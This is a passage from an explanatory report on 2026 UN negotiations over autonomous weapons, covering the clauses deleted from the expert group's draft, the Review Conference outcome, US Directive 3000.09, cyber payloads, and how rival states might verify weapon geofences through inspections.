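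Russia, India and Israel also complained that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct them. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. The terms were dropped anyway. Without the records that traceability would require, investigators would find it hard to tell whether a geofence had failed or a commander had drawn it in the wrong place.

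The chair removed the clause against making or acquiring weapons that can't be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal but accepted the draft as a compromise.

Many of the other cuts were made behind closed doors on the last day, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua story relaying Washington Post reporting. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Besides predictability and reliability, the two countries removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack.

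Critics feared that changing the June draft's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" might allow a machine to do the controlling. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Pakistan had said that control includes setting a weapon's area, duration and target features in advance. On that reading, a built-in limiter is one way a person controls a weapon after the link is lost.

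### The November Review Conference

The expert group's report isn't binding. It went to a Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, where the convention's members had to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

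The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules.

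The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group also decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding version there too.

The deleted clauses could come back. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a future treaty to keep the elements that were in the group's July draft report and to add two rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude objects such as bridges that become military objectives only through their location or use. The second rule would suit built-in target checks, since a sensor can recognise a tank but can't easily tell who is using a bridge.

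### Directive 3000.09

The United States already has a more specific rule for its own forces. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must ensure that these weapons complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or request further input from its operator before continuing.

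This is close to a requirement for a geofence and an expiry date, and it favours stopping early over overrunning. But it doesn't set a maximum area or time, so the limits can be as wide as the commander intends. The directive also requires retesting after changes to a weapon's software, to check that critical safety features still work.

The directive may be about to change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days. Tan reports that the government had published no new version by late September, and that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble text that American diplomats had just helped to delete in Geneva. The Pentagon may still keep these provisions, because a government may want to keep a rule for itself without making it an international obligation, but a state can revise its own directive without anyone else's agreement.

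### Rules for cyber payloads

Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber capabilities, and no treaty requires attack software to have an expiry date, a target check or a way to delete itself. The UN definition of an autonomous weapon covers engagements that result in loss of life, so it would leave out a program that wipes servers unless someone died because of it.

The general law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations during a war. An attack like NotPetya, which had no check limiting it to its apparent target, would be hard to reconcile with the ban on indiscriminate attacks. But states disagree about whether an operation that only deletes data or disables computers counts as an "attack". If it doesn't, the rules on proportionality and most precautions may not apply.

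Outside armed conflict, the closest equivalent is a set of voluntary norms that a UN group agreed on in 2015. Under these norms, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure and should try to prevent malicious tools from spreading. The norm on spreading is relevant to the leak of EternalBlue, but it doesn't mention any technical limit.

The US Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities since 2011. A reviewer could ask how a payload recognises its target and when it stops, but the answers normally stay secret. A payload can also be out of date before its review is finished, because attackers adapt their code to each new version of the target's software.

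### Proving a limit to a rival

Governments can't learn much from a rival's review if they never see it. If two governments wanted to reassure each other about their autonomous weapons, a geofence might be one of the easier limits to prove, and would certainly be easier to prove than a promise not to strike first.

A geofence would be easier to verify than a promise not to strike first. It needs only a boundary and a position, and inspectors could examine how it uses them while the weapon is in a hangar. The promise concerns a decision that leaders would make in a future crisis, so no peacetime inspection can settle what they will do. Building the promise into a weapon would be harder still, because the weapon would have to work out who had started the war from incomplete and possibly false reports.

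They would have to establish three things:

1. The program checks the boundary correctly. Inspectors or a neutral laboratory could read the code, and could use the formal methods that NASA's team applied to Safeguard.
2. The same program is in the weapon. Inspectors could compare a hash of the approved code with a hash of what is stored in the weapon's memory.
3. The program can actually stop the weapon. Inspectors could feed it simulated positions on both sides of the boundary and see whether it cuts the engine or disarms the warhead.

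A dishonest owner could defeat the second step by programming the weapon to report the expected hash whatever code it was running. Inspectors would therefore have to read the weapon's memory with their own equipment or rely on a tamper-resistant chip that both governments trusted.

Even a perfect program can't restrict a weapon if the owner can load any boundary. Inspectors would have to check the coordinates too, or the program would need a permanent outer limit that no mission file could override. The owner could also cheat without changing the program, by feeding the weapon false satellite signals that place it inside its home territory while it crosses the border. The position input is already difficult to protect from an enemy, and an owner who wants to spoof it also has physical access to the weapon.

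Inspectors would also need to check the rest of the arsenal. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly omitted the geofence from 50 of them. Inspectors who choose 57 drones at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only five drones lack the geofence, the same inspection has about a 25% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% would take about 450 drones. Five unrestricted drones might be tolerable if each carries a few kilograms of explosive, but not if they carry nuclear warheads. These calculations also exclude any drones the state has hidden elsewhere.

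Inspections also carry a military risk. An enemy who learns the boundary knows where the weapon can't follow, and one who reads the code may find a way to make the weapon stop. Türkiye said for the record in Geneva that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. A neutral laboratory would reduce this problem if both sides could agree on one.

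The owner of a cyber payload usually has too much to lose by showing it to a rival, because the rival could then find and repair the flaw it exploits. The owner could show only the expiry and target checks, but that wouldn't prove they belonged to the program it meant to use. In practice, outsiders examine a payload's limits after its release, as Symantec did with Stuxnet.

### What a software update does to the proof

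A hash shows whether code has changed but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu changes the hash as completely as deleting the geofence does. After any update, the rival knows only that the weapon no longer contains the program the inspectors approved.

How long an inspection's findings stay valid depends on how quickly the owner can change the weapon. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Adding warheads across a whole missile force takes months of work that satellites might detect, but an owner might replace a drone's software in an hour inside a closed building. If inspectors come every 30 days, the owner could remove the drone's geofence after they leave and restore it before they return.

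Armies can't stop updating their weapons, because they have to fix faults and respond to new jamming. One solution is to put the geofence in a separate unit, as NASA did with Safeguard, and let the owner change everything else. Inspectors could then seal the unit and check the seal on each visit. The cut-off for the engine or warhead has to run through the sealed unit, so that an updated autopilot can't bypass it. Even then, a broken seal only reveals tampering afterwards, and in a crisis the owner might not care.

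Storing the geofence in permanent memory would make it slower to change, because technicians would have to replace a chip in each weapon. But the army would also have to replace those chips to correct a mistake in the geofence or to move it when a front line moved. A limit set by a mine's battery is easier to check and harder to change. Inspectors can test a sample to see how long the batteries last, and a software update can't put more energy into them. The owner would have to open each mine and fit a larger battery.

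The clause on reviewing modifications, which the expert group dropped, would have asked a state to hold a new legal review if an update significantly affected how a weapon chose its targets or its likely effects. Removing a geofence would normally have called for a review, but the clause would not have let a rival inspect anything. Parties to Additional Protocol I arguably already have a duty to review such changes, since they in effect create a new weapon. Other states' duties depend on their own rules, such as the retesting requirement in Directive 3000.09.
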